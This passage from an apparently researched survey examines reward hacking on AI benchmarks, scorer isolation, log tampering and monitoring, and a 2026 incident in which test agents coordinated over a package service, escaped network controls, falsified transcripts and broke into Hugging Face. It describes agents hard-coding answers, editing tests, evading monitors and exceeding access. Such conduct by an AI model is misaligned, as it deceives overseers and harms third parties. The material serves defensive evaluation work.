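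Stronger evidence comes from comparing runs with the real sandbox on and off. In 88 usable pairs of runs, 45 commands ran with the sandbox off but were blocked with it on, and none ran only with it on. All the tests used one Windows machine and a benchmark built for this study, so the percentages may not carry over to other systems.

### A ledger that lost entries under load

The ledger recorded every approval, execution, receipt and close-out when the benchmark ran one action at a time, but it lost entries when several processes wrote at once. It lost 9.66% of the records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Some lines were also damaged, and the software that read the ledger skipped them without a warning.

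Jing fixed the losses by making writers take turns and wait until each entry was on disk. Repeated tests with up to eight writers then lost no entries, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The agent had no write access to this ledger, and the losses occurred without tampering. An agent that wanted an incomplete record could still exploit them, because an agent allowed to run many actions in parallel partly controls the load on the ledger. Engineers should test completeness at the highest load the agent can create, and have the log service delay each action until its entry is safely stored. The same fault could occur in the coding example, where the harness, the scorer and the agent's own programs all append to the same log.

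The ledger also became slower to search as it grew. At 50,000 entries, looking up a recent approval took about 164 milliseconds. Jing reduced this to under one millisecond by starting the search from the end, but finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds. A monitor that must check an old record before blocking an action would have this delay.

### A way to report a broken test

Locking a scorer also locks in any errors in its tests. If a locked test rejects correct work, an honest agent can only fail or stop. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied agents facing tests that reject correct work and gave some of them a tool for reporting the problem to a person. The agents kept their existing permissions, including the ability to edit the visible tests.

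The experiment used nine programming problems with known faults in their tests or checkers. Eight models attempted each problem five times with the reporting tool, five times with a written policy against gaming the tests, five times with both, and five times with neither. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent hard-coded an answer or edited a test file, even when its solution was correct.

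| Condition | Reward hacking, of 360 runs | Hard-coded answers | Edited test files | Edits that made a wrong solution pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 (23.6%) | 50 | 35 | 2 |
| Reporting tool | 54 (15.0%) | 32 | 22 | 2 |
| Written policy | 35 (9.7%) | 12 | 23 | 3 |
| Both | 19 (5.3%) | 4 | 15 | 3 |

The fall from 23.6% to 5.3% was therefore the effect of both remedies together, and the policy alone had a larger effect than the tool alone. Agents solved about the same share of problems with both remedies (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%), at about the same cost. Of the tool's 154 reports, 153 described the actual fault. In the conditions with the tool, monitoring the agents' reasoning and code comments identified the fault in 38.2% of runs, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%.

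However, the last column of the table shows that edits that turned a wrong solution into a recorded pass did not become rarer, although the numbers are too small to detect a modest change. All of these edits came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most edits in the experiment accompanied correct solutions, including 30 of the 35 made with neither remedy. In those cases, the agent had apparently changed a faulty test that would have rejected the correct solution.

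A locked scorer and a reporting tool therefore complement each other. The two remedies together nearly eliminated hard-coding, which a lock cannot stop. Most of the remaining cases were test edits, which a lock makes harmless. But a lock alone would have recorded many of those correct solutions as failures, so engineers need the reports to find and repair the faulty tests.

Some of the improvement may come from wording, as Gomez acknowledges. The tool's instructions told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming the tests, and the combined condition said they "must escalate rather than proceed", which neither separate condition said. The study also kept only models that had hacked in at least 8% of their baseline runs. Since those runs apparently also served as the baseline for comparison, chance alone would produce some decline, though far less than the study found. Because all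 the runs used the same nine problems, the results may not apply to other kinds of broken test.

### What instructions can and cannot do

Simpler remedies than a reporting tool also reduced cheating. Ghosh added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and repeated the same 60 impossible tasks, on which it had cheated 22 times. Sonnet cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when told not to special-case tests. Its success on the original tasks did not change.

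Other models responded less predictably. In Gomez's experiment, a short instruction against reward hacking reduced the overall rate only to 16.9%, and the rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash doubled from 24.4% to 48.9%. Jing told three models to require approval before any dangerous action and then had them judge disguised commands. They let through between 90% and 100%, if requests for approval are again counted as permission. Judging commands is harder than refraining from a shortcut, but a model would have to do it well for an instruction to replace an access rule.

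A reporting tool also needs its own rule, because it gives the agent another permitted way to write data. In the coding example, the typed policy could let the agent create a defect report but not edit it later, and let only engineers mark a test as faulty. If the scorer automatically dropped every test the agent reported, an agent that passed 30 of 40 tests could report the other ten and again score 30/30. Gomez's tool avoids this by sending the report to a person and returning a fixed receipt that does not show whether anyone agreed.

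## What isolation would have stopped in recorded agent runs

In the experiments on locked scorers, researchers set up an opportunity to cheat and measured how often agents took it. Benchmark operators also have records of thousands of ordinary runs, and in some of them agents found ways to cheat that nobody had set up. *BenchShield* collects such runs and identifies which common forms of isolation would have blocked each method. It also includes software that checks new runs as they happen, based on the same model of how a benchmark produces a score.

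### From setup to published score

The model divides an evaluation into six phases: the infrastructure sets up the environment, the agent works, its work is handed off, the scorer computes an outcome, a collector reads the score, and the infrastructure releases logs or feedback.

Within these phases, the software tracks seven types of event. Six concern access and influence: a resource becomes visible to someone, someone changes a resource, a declared object crosses the handoff, the scorer runs on a set of inputs, the collector reads a score from some source, and the infrastructure releases something. The seventh is a judgement by a language model auditor about what a piece of evidence means, for example that a downloaded file contained the answers. These judgements can change the verdict on a run but not the record of the other six types.

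A trustworthy score has to meet seven conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| I1, observation | The agent cannot see protected material, such as the expected answers. |
| I2, authority | The agent cannot change or control anything that belongs to the scorer. |
| I3, handoff | The agent's work reaches the scorer only through the declared handoff. |
| I4, provenance | The reported score comes from the scorer's own output. |
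| I5, failure handling | A crash, a timeout or a garbled result never counts as success. |
| I6, release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers from earlier runs give the agent nothing it should not have. |
| I7, meaning | The evidence the scorer accepts shows what the benchmark was meant to measure. |

In the example with 40 tests, the rule that dropped crashed tests violates I5. A repair that handles only the 40 tested inputs can meet the first six conditions and still fail I7.

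*BenchShield* specifies its model in TLA+, the language Louck used for agent memory, and checks it in three ways. Safe configurations must never reach a state that violates I1 to I6. At least one honest run must be able to finish, because a model that forbade everything would pass the first check. Unsafe configurations should produce a concrete sequence of events that ends in a violation. The model records I7 only as a question for a reviewer, because access rules cannot determine what a result means. The checks do not test whether a real container behaves as the model assumes. *BenchShield* relies on the operating system and the container software to enforce those assumptions.

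A configuration file connects the model to a particular task by stating who owns each resource and what may cross the handoff. Before any agent runs, *BenchShield* traces how the agent's influence, or protected information, could reach a place where it would break a condition. On Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks, it found 66% of the complete routes that agents had used in an average attempt, and 77% when the researchers pooled five attempts. An existing scanner, BenchJack, found 23% with pooling. *BenchShield*'s pooled score fell to 43% when it also had to name the channel the agent had used.

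### Two full scores from an isolated scorer

Two runs from Terminal-Bench 3 show failures that a separate scorer does not prevent. In the first, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean. The scorer ran in its own environment, applied the submitted changes and rebuilt the project from scratch. However, the submission included a setting that weakened the scorer's check, and the scorer gave an invalid proof the full score of 1.00. No one had tampered with the scorer's files or the stored score. The agent had controlled part of the scorer's configuration through the declared handoff, so the run violated I2 and I3, and the accepted result no longer had its intended meaning.

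The second task was to work out which telecom billing records belonged to the same customer. The agent found the answer labels in a public copy of the benchmark, converted them to the required format and submitted them by the only permitted route. The file was correct, passed all ten tests and again scored 1.00. In another run of the same task, an agent built a working method from the billing records and received the same score. The scorer cannot determine from the two submissions how each agent got its answer.

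Engineers can fix the Lean failure by keeping the checker's settings out of the submission. No restriction on the customer file would help, because it contains what the task asked for. Engineers would instead have to keep the answers out of the agent's reach or examine how the agent produced the file.

### The 456 runs

The researchers selected 456 runs with complete records from 23,648 SkillsBench runs, 7,834 ClawsBench runs and the public automated checks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 3 run on their tasks. Three people independently judged whether the agent in each run engaged in reward hacking, meaning it tried to raise its score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task.

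| Benchmark | Runs selected | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 383 | 252 |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench | 18 | 14 |
| Total | 456 | 314 |

The 314 runs contain 419 episodes. An episode is one causal route, including any retries, and 80 of the runs contain more than one.

The researchers selected the runs, and the corpus includes exploits that somebody deliberately elicited as well as ones that arose naturally, so 314 of 456, or 69%, is not the rate at which agents cheat. The 69% also includes attempts that failed. As an example of how much selection matters, SkillsBench and ClawsBench together supplied 62 runs with reward hacking from a pool of 31,482, or 0.2%. The true share in that pool could be much higher, because the corpus leaves out nearly all of it.

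The corpus is more useful for learning how cheating happens. Agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. The openings they used were mostly in the task package from the start. Inspecting the package can therefore reveal an opening, but confirming that an agent used it requires a record of the run.

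Many episodes also involved a chain of weaknesses. In 110 of them, the first and last weaknesses were different, and 106 of these chains crossed from one condition to another. Seeing protected material (I1) came first 69 times and last 4 times, while failures of provenance or failure handling (I4 and I5) came first 5 times and last 77 times. Fixing an early weakness could therefore prevent a violation that a defender would otherwise notice only at the score.

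### What each mechanism would have removed

For each episode, the researchers asked whether a given mechanism alone would have made the route impossible. They then counted task packages, each made up of a task, its files and its environment. A package counts as removed for a condition only if the mechanism would have stopped every recorded exploit of that condition in that package.

| Mechanism, used alone | Exposed packages removed | Effect on I5 and I7 |
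|---|---|---|
| Separate environment for the scorer | 82–95% on I1 to I4, and some on I6 | none |
| Scorer's files hidden until scoring | most of the same effect on I1 | none |
| Unprivileged user account for the agent | about half on I1 and I2 | none |
| Task files made read-only | about a third on I2 | none |
| Operating-system hardening | about 2% | none |
| Network access blocked | about 2% | none |
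| Fresh environment for each run, or resource limits | none | none |

For I1, hiding the scorer's files provides most of the benefit of a separate environment. This means that most leaks came from answer files in the agent's own environment. Making files read-only helps less because the agent can still influence the scorer through altered software packages, running services and its submission.

The guideline for terminal tasks discussed earlier favours giving agents administrator rights. This has a drawback, since an unprivileged account would have closed about half of the exposed packages on I1 and I2. But a separate environment for the scorer would have closed more while letting the agent keep those rights, so it is the better choice for a benchmark that needs to give agents wide permissions.

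The low figures for hardening and network blocking are specific to these benchmarks, where most exploits were local, and other systems may still need both mechanisms. The count is also biased towards barriers that were missing during the runs, because a route that was already closed would have produced few exploits to record.

I5 and I7 depend on how the scorer interprets what it receives, which isolation does not change. I5 is fairly easy to fix in the scorer's code, as in the 40-test example. I7 is harder because engineers have to improve the tests or find out how the agent reached its answer.

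The formal model predicted that a separate environment would block I1, I3 and I4 completely, but some routes remained in the recorded runs. Some went through a mailbox or chat database that the task required the agent to use, and others through the public web or the task's instructions. In the remaining cases, the declared submission contained a harmful payload. The model cannot represent these routes because it treats the mailbox, chat database, web and instructions as public information, and a submission as a single object. The routes all use permitted channels, and they show that the reliability of a proof about access rules depends on its list of resources.

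In one recorded exploit, the agent could not write to the directory where the scorer would look for its answer, so it placed a file there through the sandbox's management service, which accepted its requests without authentication. The scorer rejected the file, and the run scored zero. The task's files don't mention this service, so the benchmark's designers could not have found the weakness by reviewing them. Every benchmark that uses the same sandbox configuration has the same weakness.

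### What happens when agents run behind the barriers

All of these percentages rest on the researchers' judgment, after the runs, of which routes the barriers would have closed. The researchers did not rerun the agents with the barriers in place, and an agent that loses one route might look for another or return to the task. The percentages also cover each condition separately, so they do not measure how many runs would have become honest. For example, if a separate environment removes a package's I1 exposure, an agent may still pass that task with work that fails I7.

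The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* ran agents in both the original environment and a hardened one. Hardening reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%. Agents completed about the same share of tasks in each setting (83.2% in one and 82.8% in the other), so the protection apparently didn't hinder their work. These results are better evidence about behaviour than an analysis of recorded runs, because the agents could respond to the barriers.

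Both studies found that the boundary around the scorer matters most. But in the experiment, hardening that boundary alone reduced exploits by only 41.5%, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%. All the measures together reduced them by 87.7%. Agents switching to other routes could explain why a single measure achieved less than the 82–95% attributed to a separate environment. The studies also used different tasks and counted different things, packages in one and runs in the other, which may contribute to the gap. A benchmark operator should not expect moving the scorer to reduce cheating by 82–95%.

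### Telling an open route from a used one

Agents sometimes leave an open route unused, as in some runs of the billing task, so *BenchShield* gives each run one of four verdicts: no violation found, route open but not used, agent violation, or no verdict because evidence is missing or contradictory. An attempt counts as a violation even if it did not affect the score.

To test these verdicts, the researchers chose 60 tasks where inspecting the package could not settle what the agent had done. They planned three runs of each task: the reference solution, a live agent guided towards an honest solution, and a replay of a recorded exploit. They could not set up or start 36 of the 180 planned runs.

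| Type of run | No violation found | Route open, not used | Agent violation | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent, open route | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

The system reached a verdict on 126 of the 144 runs (87.5%), and 121 of those verdicts (96%) were correct. Counting missing verdicts as errors, its accuracy was 84%. It never gave an exploit a clean verdict, which matters most to someone deciding whether to publish a score. However, it wrongly accused three honest agents and reached no verdict on another ten. Real use would probably be harder, because the exploits came from a corpus the researchers had studied and the honest agents had help staying honest.

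The basic check of events needs no language model and takes less than two minutes. With the auditors included, a run costs $5 to $10. Some violations are visible only to the auditors. In one task, the agent had to submit a program that plans a robot's movements. When the scorer ran it, the program altered the robot's physical model so that almost any movement would pass. Because the scorer's own process made the change, even a complete record of system activity would have listed the scorer as the actor. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. An auditor traced the change to the agent by reading the program and its earlier versions, in which the agent had debugged the alteration.

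### How much a transcript reveals

The researchers also gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome, with no records from the infrastructure. On a small sample of runs from 26 tasks, it classified 36% correctly. It missed 65% of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly flagged 62.5% of those without it.

The researchers conclude that a transcript alone does not contain enough evidence. But a detector with no useful evidence should be right about half the time on a balanced sample, and the transcript reader was right only 36% of the time. It was probably misled by something in the transcripts, or used a different definition of reward hacking from the people who set the labels. The 36% is also not directly comparable with the full system's 96%, because the transcript reader had to answer every time while the full system could decline.

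Results elsewhere are much better. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The models saw only the rendered transcripts, and the two best exceeded 93% accuracy. On the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns, the four strongest models with full coverage scored between 76% and 83%, which was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets. They almost always recognised a rewritten scoring function, which is easy to see in a transcript. They were least accurate, at 54% to 72%, when an agent had manipulated the surrounding environment, though that category had at most 43 examples.

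Part of the difference between the two studies may come from how people labelled the runs. If reviewers decide from the transcript whether an agent cheated, the evidence must be in the transcript. The reviewers of the 456 runs also used the scorer's source code, the outcome records and the task configuration, so some of their labels depend on facts that a transcript reader never sees, such as whether the scorer read the file that the agent had changed. Quan and colleagues also caution that transcript length, task type and labelling method all vary between their sources, so tool use may not be the reason some sources are harder than others.

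A reliable record does not guarantee a correct judgement either. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave monitors a log kept by the host, which the agent could not alter. The agent had to match orders with delivery records and could see a score that it could inflate. Using this log and a list of the resulting changes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 of 14 runs with an exploit attempt and flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Another 30 runs were scripted to use an exploit that the monitor's instructions did not name. Gemini usually described the agent's actions correctly but never called them manipulation, even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score.

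A check with two fixed rules caught all 14 known exploits. This result was partly guaranteed, because Kezendirane used the same two conditions to label the attempts. The rules did not cover the unfamiliar exploit. Although the study is small and its tasks are simple, it separates two problems that the comparison of 96% with 36% combines. Better records help a monitor establish what happened, but the monitor still has to recognise that the agent's action defeated the purpose of the task.

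### The argument that logs are necessary

People use a benchmark score to infer that an agent has some ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to deploy. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail alone cannot support any of these inferences. An agent may pass by copying an answer, fail because a tool was missing, or reach the right result after a dangerous step. They argue that evaluators need logs to tell these cases apart, though they don't claim that reading logs is sufficient.

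The main demonstration uses τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer under a written company policy. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. Language models then looked for signs that the benchmark was at fault, and people checked every task. This process found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0% across 13 agents.

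These averages imply that agents reliably solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. Broken tasks would explain such a low rate, but because the search started with unusually low scores, reviewers could also have removed some tasks that were merely hard. A team at Amazon independently reached the same conclusion on 41 of the 50 tasks, which makes a large error unlikely. Faulty tasks, like the broken tests in Gomez's experiment, can cause good work to be marked as failed without any tampering.

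On 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break company policy. The logs also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar benchmark scores.

The first of three objections that Kirgis and colleagues answer is that benchmarks simply need better design. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, especially in long tasks. The isolation results support both sides. A separate scorer would have removed most of the recorded exposure on I1 to I4 without anyone reading a log, and a stricter scorer could deal with I5. But design alone could not guarantee I7, and the researchers learned which openings mattered by studying recorded runs. The need for logs also depends on the claim. If an operator claims only that a certain patch passes certain tests, a protected scorer and a saved copy of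 the patch may be enough. A claim that the agent can repair software needs evidence of how the agent worked.

They also reject the objection that only outcomes matter and that an unexpected shortcut is therefore a success like any other. They argue that a benchmark exists to predict performance elsewhere, and a shortcut may stop working after a small change in the environment. For example, the agent that copied the billing answers would fail with the same method on any company's records for which nobody had published the labels.

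The last objection is that language models have to do most of the reading, which brings back the unreliability that logs were meant to remove. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour is easier than carrying out a long task, and that close reading costs less than running more tests. Measured against the human review of the airline tasks, their two model judges found 92% and 96% of the faulty tasks, but 34% and 27% of the tasks they flagged were sound. The judges work well as a first filter when people check the results, as happened here, but automatically removing every flagged task would have thrown out 9 to 12 good ones.

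The argument also depends on what counts as a log. Kirgis and colleagues want it to include everything the agent received, each step it took, and the scorer's input, rubric and decision. The transcript reader that scored 36% had much less than that, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that missing context is the most common obstacle to this kind of analysis. An agent or harness that can leave entries out of the log can create that obstacle deliberately, so anyone who uses logs to judge scores has to protect the logs at least as well as the scores.

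## Deployed agents: protections in use and incidents of 2026

Few agents in everyday use protect their logs that well. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source assistants that run on a user's machine and can use its files, shell and messaging accounts. OpenClaw is the original, IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot has a deliberately small codebase, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

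### Log protection in four assistants

The researchers found no operating-system protection for the log in three of the assistants and partial protection in NemoClaw. They then tested whether an outsider who could only send messages to an assistant could change its log in ways that an append-only rule would forbid. Other tests used a malicious skill, a third-party add-on. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in at least one of three attempts.

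| | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system protection for the log | none | none | none | partial |
| Outsider changed the log | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Skill evaded the security audit | yes | not applicable | not applicable | yes |
| Skill wrote into the assistant's memory | yes | not applicable | yes | yes |

Nanobot's log survived without any protection of its own, while NemoClaw's partial protection failed. The likely reason is Nanobot's sandbox, which also stopped all five tests aimed at the assistant's code, settings and credentials. But the sandbox is off by default and the researchers had turned it on, so a log kept under the default settings may be less secure than the table suggests.

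The attacks on the logs apparently needed little beyond the permissions that the assistants already had, and an assistant that tampered without outside prompting would have the same permissions. Part of the problem is that developers think of logs as temporary data. In the general design that Pirch and colleagues drew from existing assistants, log files belong with the task queue and tool outputs, which the software can delete when a task ends, even though that is when an investigator most needs the log.

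To determine whether an attack on an ordinary desktop assistant had worked, the researchers used a monitor in the operating system's kernel that recorded events such as file writes as they happened. This gave them a record that the assistant did not write itself. They did not rely on the assistant's reply or the final state of the machine, because an assistant can undo an effect before anyone looks. At first the monitor could miss programs the assistant had started, and containers that another service had started on its behalf, so the researchers extended it to follow both.

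Dai and colleagues' audit of sixteen frameworks, described earlier, found a similar lack of independent records, so the four assistants are probably not unusual.

### What standards and law require

Security standards already cover log protection, but they were written mainly with people in mind. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sets out controls that US federal agencies must apply. Control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert chosen staff when it detects any of these. For systems where a failure would do the most harm, SP 800-53 also requires cryptographic protection and storage on a physically separate system or component.

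Under AU-9, the organisation decides who is authorized. If an agent's commands run under the harness's account, and that account may write to the log, an overwrite by the agent could count as an authorized change. Storing the log separately would help protect old entries, but the harness could still send false ones.

Another control, AC-5 (separation of duties), requires an organisation to identify the duties that different people should hold and to set access rights to match. For example, under NIST's guidance, staff who administer access control should not also administer audit functions. The control refers to individuals, so an operator who wants it to cover an agent has to treat the agent, the harness and the log service as each holding a duty, as Jing's design does.

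Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should help people identify risks, follow a product after its sale and monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 12 does not specify who may write the log, nor does it require append-only storage or a second record. A harness that writes its own log could therefore satisfy Article 12, even though Zhao's proof shows that such a log cannot establish its own completeness.

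These duties were to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that fixes bugs would normally fall outside both groups.

### A message board that needed no exploit

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit one specified vulnerability in a target program and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents' containers had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared package service.

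Two detailed accounts come from OpenAI's side of the incident: OpenAI's own technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

In May, an agent in a training run could not get a file its task required, so it left a request for it in the package service. Other agents found such notes and began to exchange information through the service. OpenAI had given all the agents credentials for the service, so they could leave notes without an exploit. By the end of May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service.

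OpenAI rebuilt the service on July 5 and 6, removed the shared credentials from new runs and restricted the requests agents could make. By July 8, agents had created another message board. Wijk and colleagues say that agents could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, because the service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

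An access matrix would have shown only a permission to fetch packages. But each request could leave something that other agents could read, so the permission also let agents write to a shared store. A typed policy would have had the same gap unless it listed the side effects of a fetch. The agents had started to cooperate in May without using an exploit. From July 8, they used exploits to get past the network controls and later to enter Hugging Face's systems.

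Broken tasks contributed to this. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents in ExploitGym could report faults mainly to each other. In Gomez's experiment, agents with faulty tests cheated less when they also had a way to report the fault and a written policy against cheating.

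### Attempts on the scorer and the transcripts

Within hours of creating the main board, the agents had worked out the flags without solving the tasks. They did not simply submit them, because they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read each transcript to check how the agent had obtained the flag. Instead, they looked for ways to make a forbidden route appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not set up a transcript check, so submitting the flags would have been enough to get a false pass.

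Checking the transcript can therefore give the agent an incentive to falsify it because, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues, the check puts the transcript on a path from the agent's actions to its reward. Here, a mistaken belief that the check existed had the same effect. An evaluator who adds a transcript check to a scorer should first make sure that the agent cannot influence how the transcript is written.

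| Target | Finding for the period to July 13 | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Agents learned about it but found no general way to fool it | Message board, and exploits against Hugging Face |
| Programs that agents had to attack | Agents prepared easier versions, but no scored task is known to have used one | Exploit |
| Transcript, as the harness recorded it | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained entries that misreported an action or its result | Exploit |
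| Transcript, after the event | The investigators found no successful change but could not rule one out | None found |
| Copies of logs in the agent's own container | Agents could change them, but these were not the official record | Access the agent already had |
| Messages on the board | Some agents tried to change or delete them, apparently without success | Unclear |

The 96 transcripts make up about 7% of the set. All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and a subtler alteration would have been harder to find. The AI classifier that searched for them also missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

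The 7% is not the rate at which agents in general falsify transcripts, because the investigators studied mainly those that had used the main board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. These agents also shared their tampering tools, so one discovery could produce dozens of cases. The 96 agents are therefore much weaker evidence of a general tendency than 96 independent agents would be.

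### Two statements about the same logs

OpenAI reports that models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs. It says that no attempt it observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see", which is hard to reconcile with the 96 altered transcripts that came from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work.

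Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed an entry after the harness had stored it. The agents had interfered with the system that carried out their tool calls, so the harness may have accurately recorded a false result, as Dai and colleagues' proxy did when a harness gave the model a false test result. OpenAI's assurance would then be of limited use to a monitor, because the unaltered log would still contain false information. Both statements could also be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from those it gave the investigators.

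The alterations left evidence. Before each one, an agent had to take preparatory actions that appeared in its transcript, and OpenAI says that the models openly described their deception in their reasoning. Someone who read the whole transcript could therefore learn that later entries were unreliable. This protection came from the models' behaviour, not from an access rule. Uesato and colleagues' agent learned to avoid a detector once training penalized what the detector caught, so a developer who penalized models for what they wrote in their reasoning might lose this evidence.

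A successful change to an old entry might leave no trace. Resetting a container removed recent activity from the transcript, and some agents tried to trigger resets for this purpose. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents succeeded. They consider large-scale hidden tampering unlikely because they would also expect to see attempts of intermediate severity, and they found only small tests. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved their methods gradually. It also does not cover July 14 to 19, when agents gained further control over OpenAI's infrastructure.

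### What the agents were trying to do

In every case of transcript tampering that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. At least one exception occurred outside the transcripts, when an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private code repository at Hugging Face and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The credentials got the agent past the access rules, and the repository's ordinary interface accepted the false description. Hugging Face never merged the change.

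These conclusions about intent depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on how well the investigators could read it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For the harmless description, its summary did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed.

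The companies also inferred different motives from different records. Hugging Face, which mainly had records of actions, believed that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who also had the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is probably better, but a log of commands would look much the same with either motive.

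### False successes in training

OpenAI also reviewed older training runs and found cases where agents were rewarded for work they had not done as intended. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to reach the original and submitted a copy. The scorer correctly found that the two matched, and training reinforced the behaviour. The agent used the exploit to get the answer, but it earned the false score through the permitted submission.

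In another case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and again received a positive reward. The problem began with a mistake in the access matrix, since a browser for writing posts did not need those rights. The case also shows that an agent can falsify a record without intending to mislead an investigator, because the task itself asked for that timestamp.

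OpenAI found both cases by rereading the models' saved reasoning. The reward records alone would not have revealed them, because a shortcut could earn the same reward as honest work. In at least one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack, the model probed systems outside its task more often as training continued.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face had to investigate without any of OpenAI's transcripts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion but that the company did not know which model was responsible. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or the applications that users host on its site.

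Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups, between July 9 and July 13. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary, which explains where the records came from. The agents had taken over a sandbox belonging to a customer of another company and used it as a base. While Hugging Face was stopping the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, then matched them with its own server logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily totals, including 7,677 actions, about 44% of the total, on July 11.

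Neither set of logs would have been fully reliable alone. The agents had administrator rights in the outside sandbox, so they could have changed or deleted the logs there. Hugging Face's logs came from a separate party, but the agents also gained full control of at least one of its production machines. Where the two sets agree, a false account would have required consistent changes in both places, which is much less likely. Hugging Face's logs cannot confirm actions that never touched its systems. The 17,600 actions include only those the company could recover.

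The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent, so Hugging Face had to decipher it before it could interpret their actions. The commercial language models it first tried for the analysis refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's evidence from an attacker's request. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An organisation that plans to rely on a second record should check in advance that it can read that record.

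Records held by different companies also made it possible to identify the source of the attack. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where its agents had stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. In its investigation, it had also seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI could not have edited Hugging Face's records, so the match was good evidence that both companies were investigating the same attack.

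### Records that OpenAI held alone

Wijk and colleagues used a similar comparison to test how complete their evidence was. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts were missing some activity, partly because of container resets. These figures cover only the main board. Agents also communicated through outside services, for which the investigators had no complete record.

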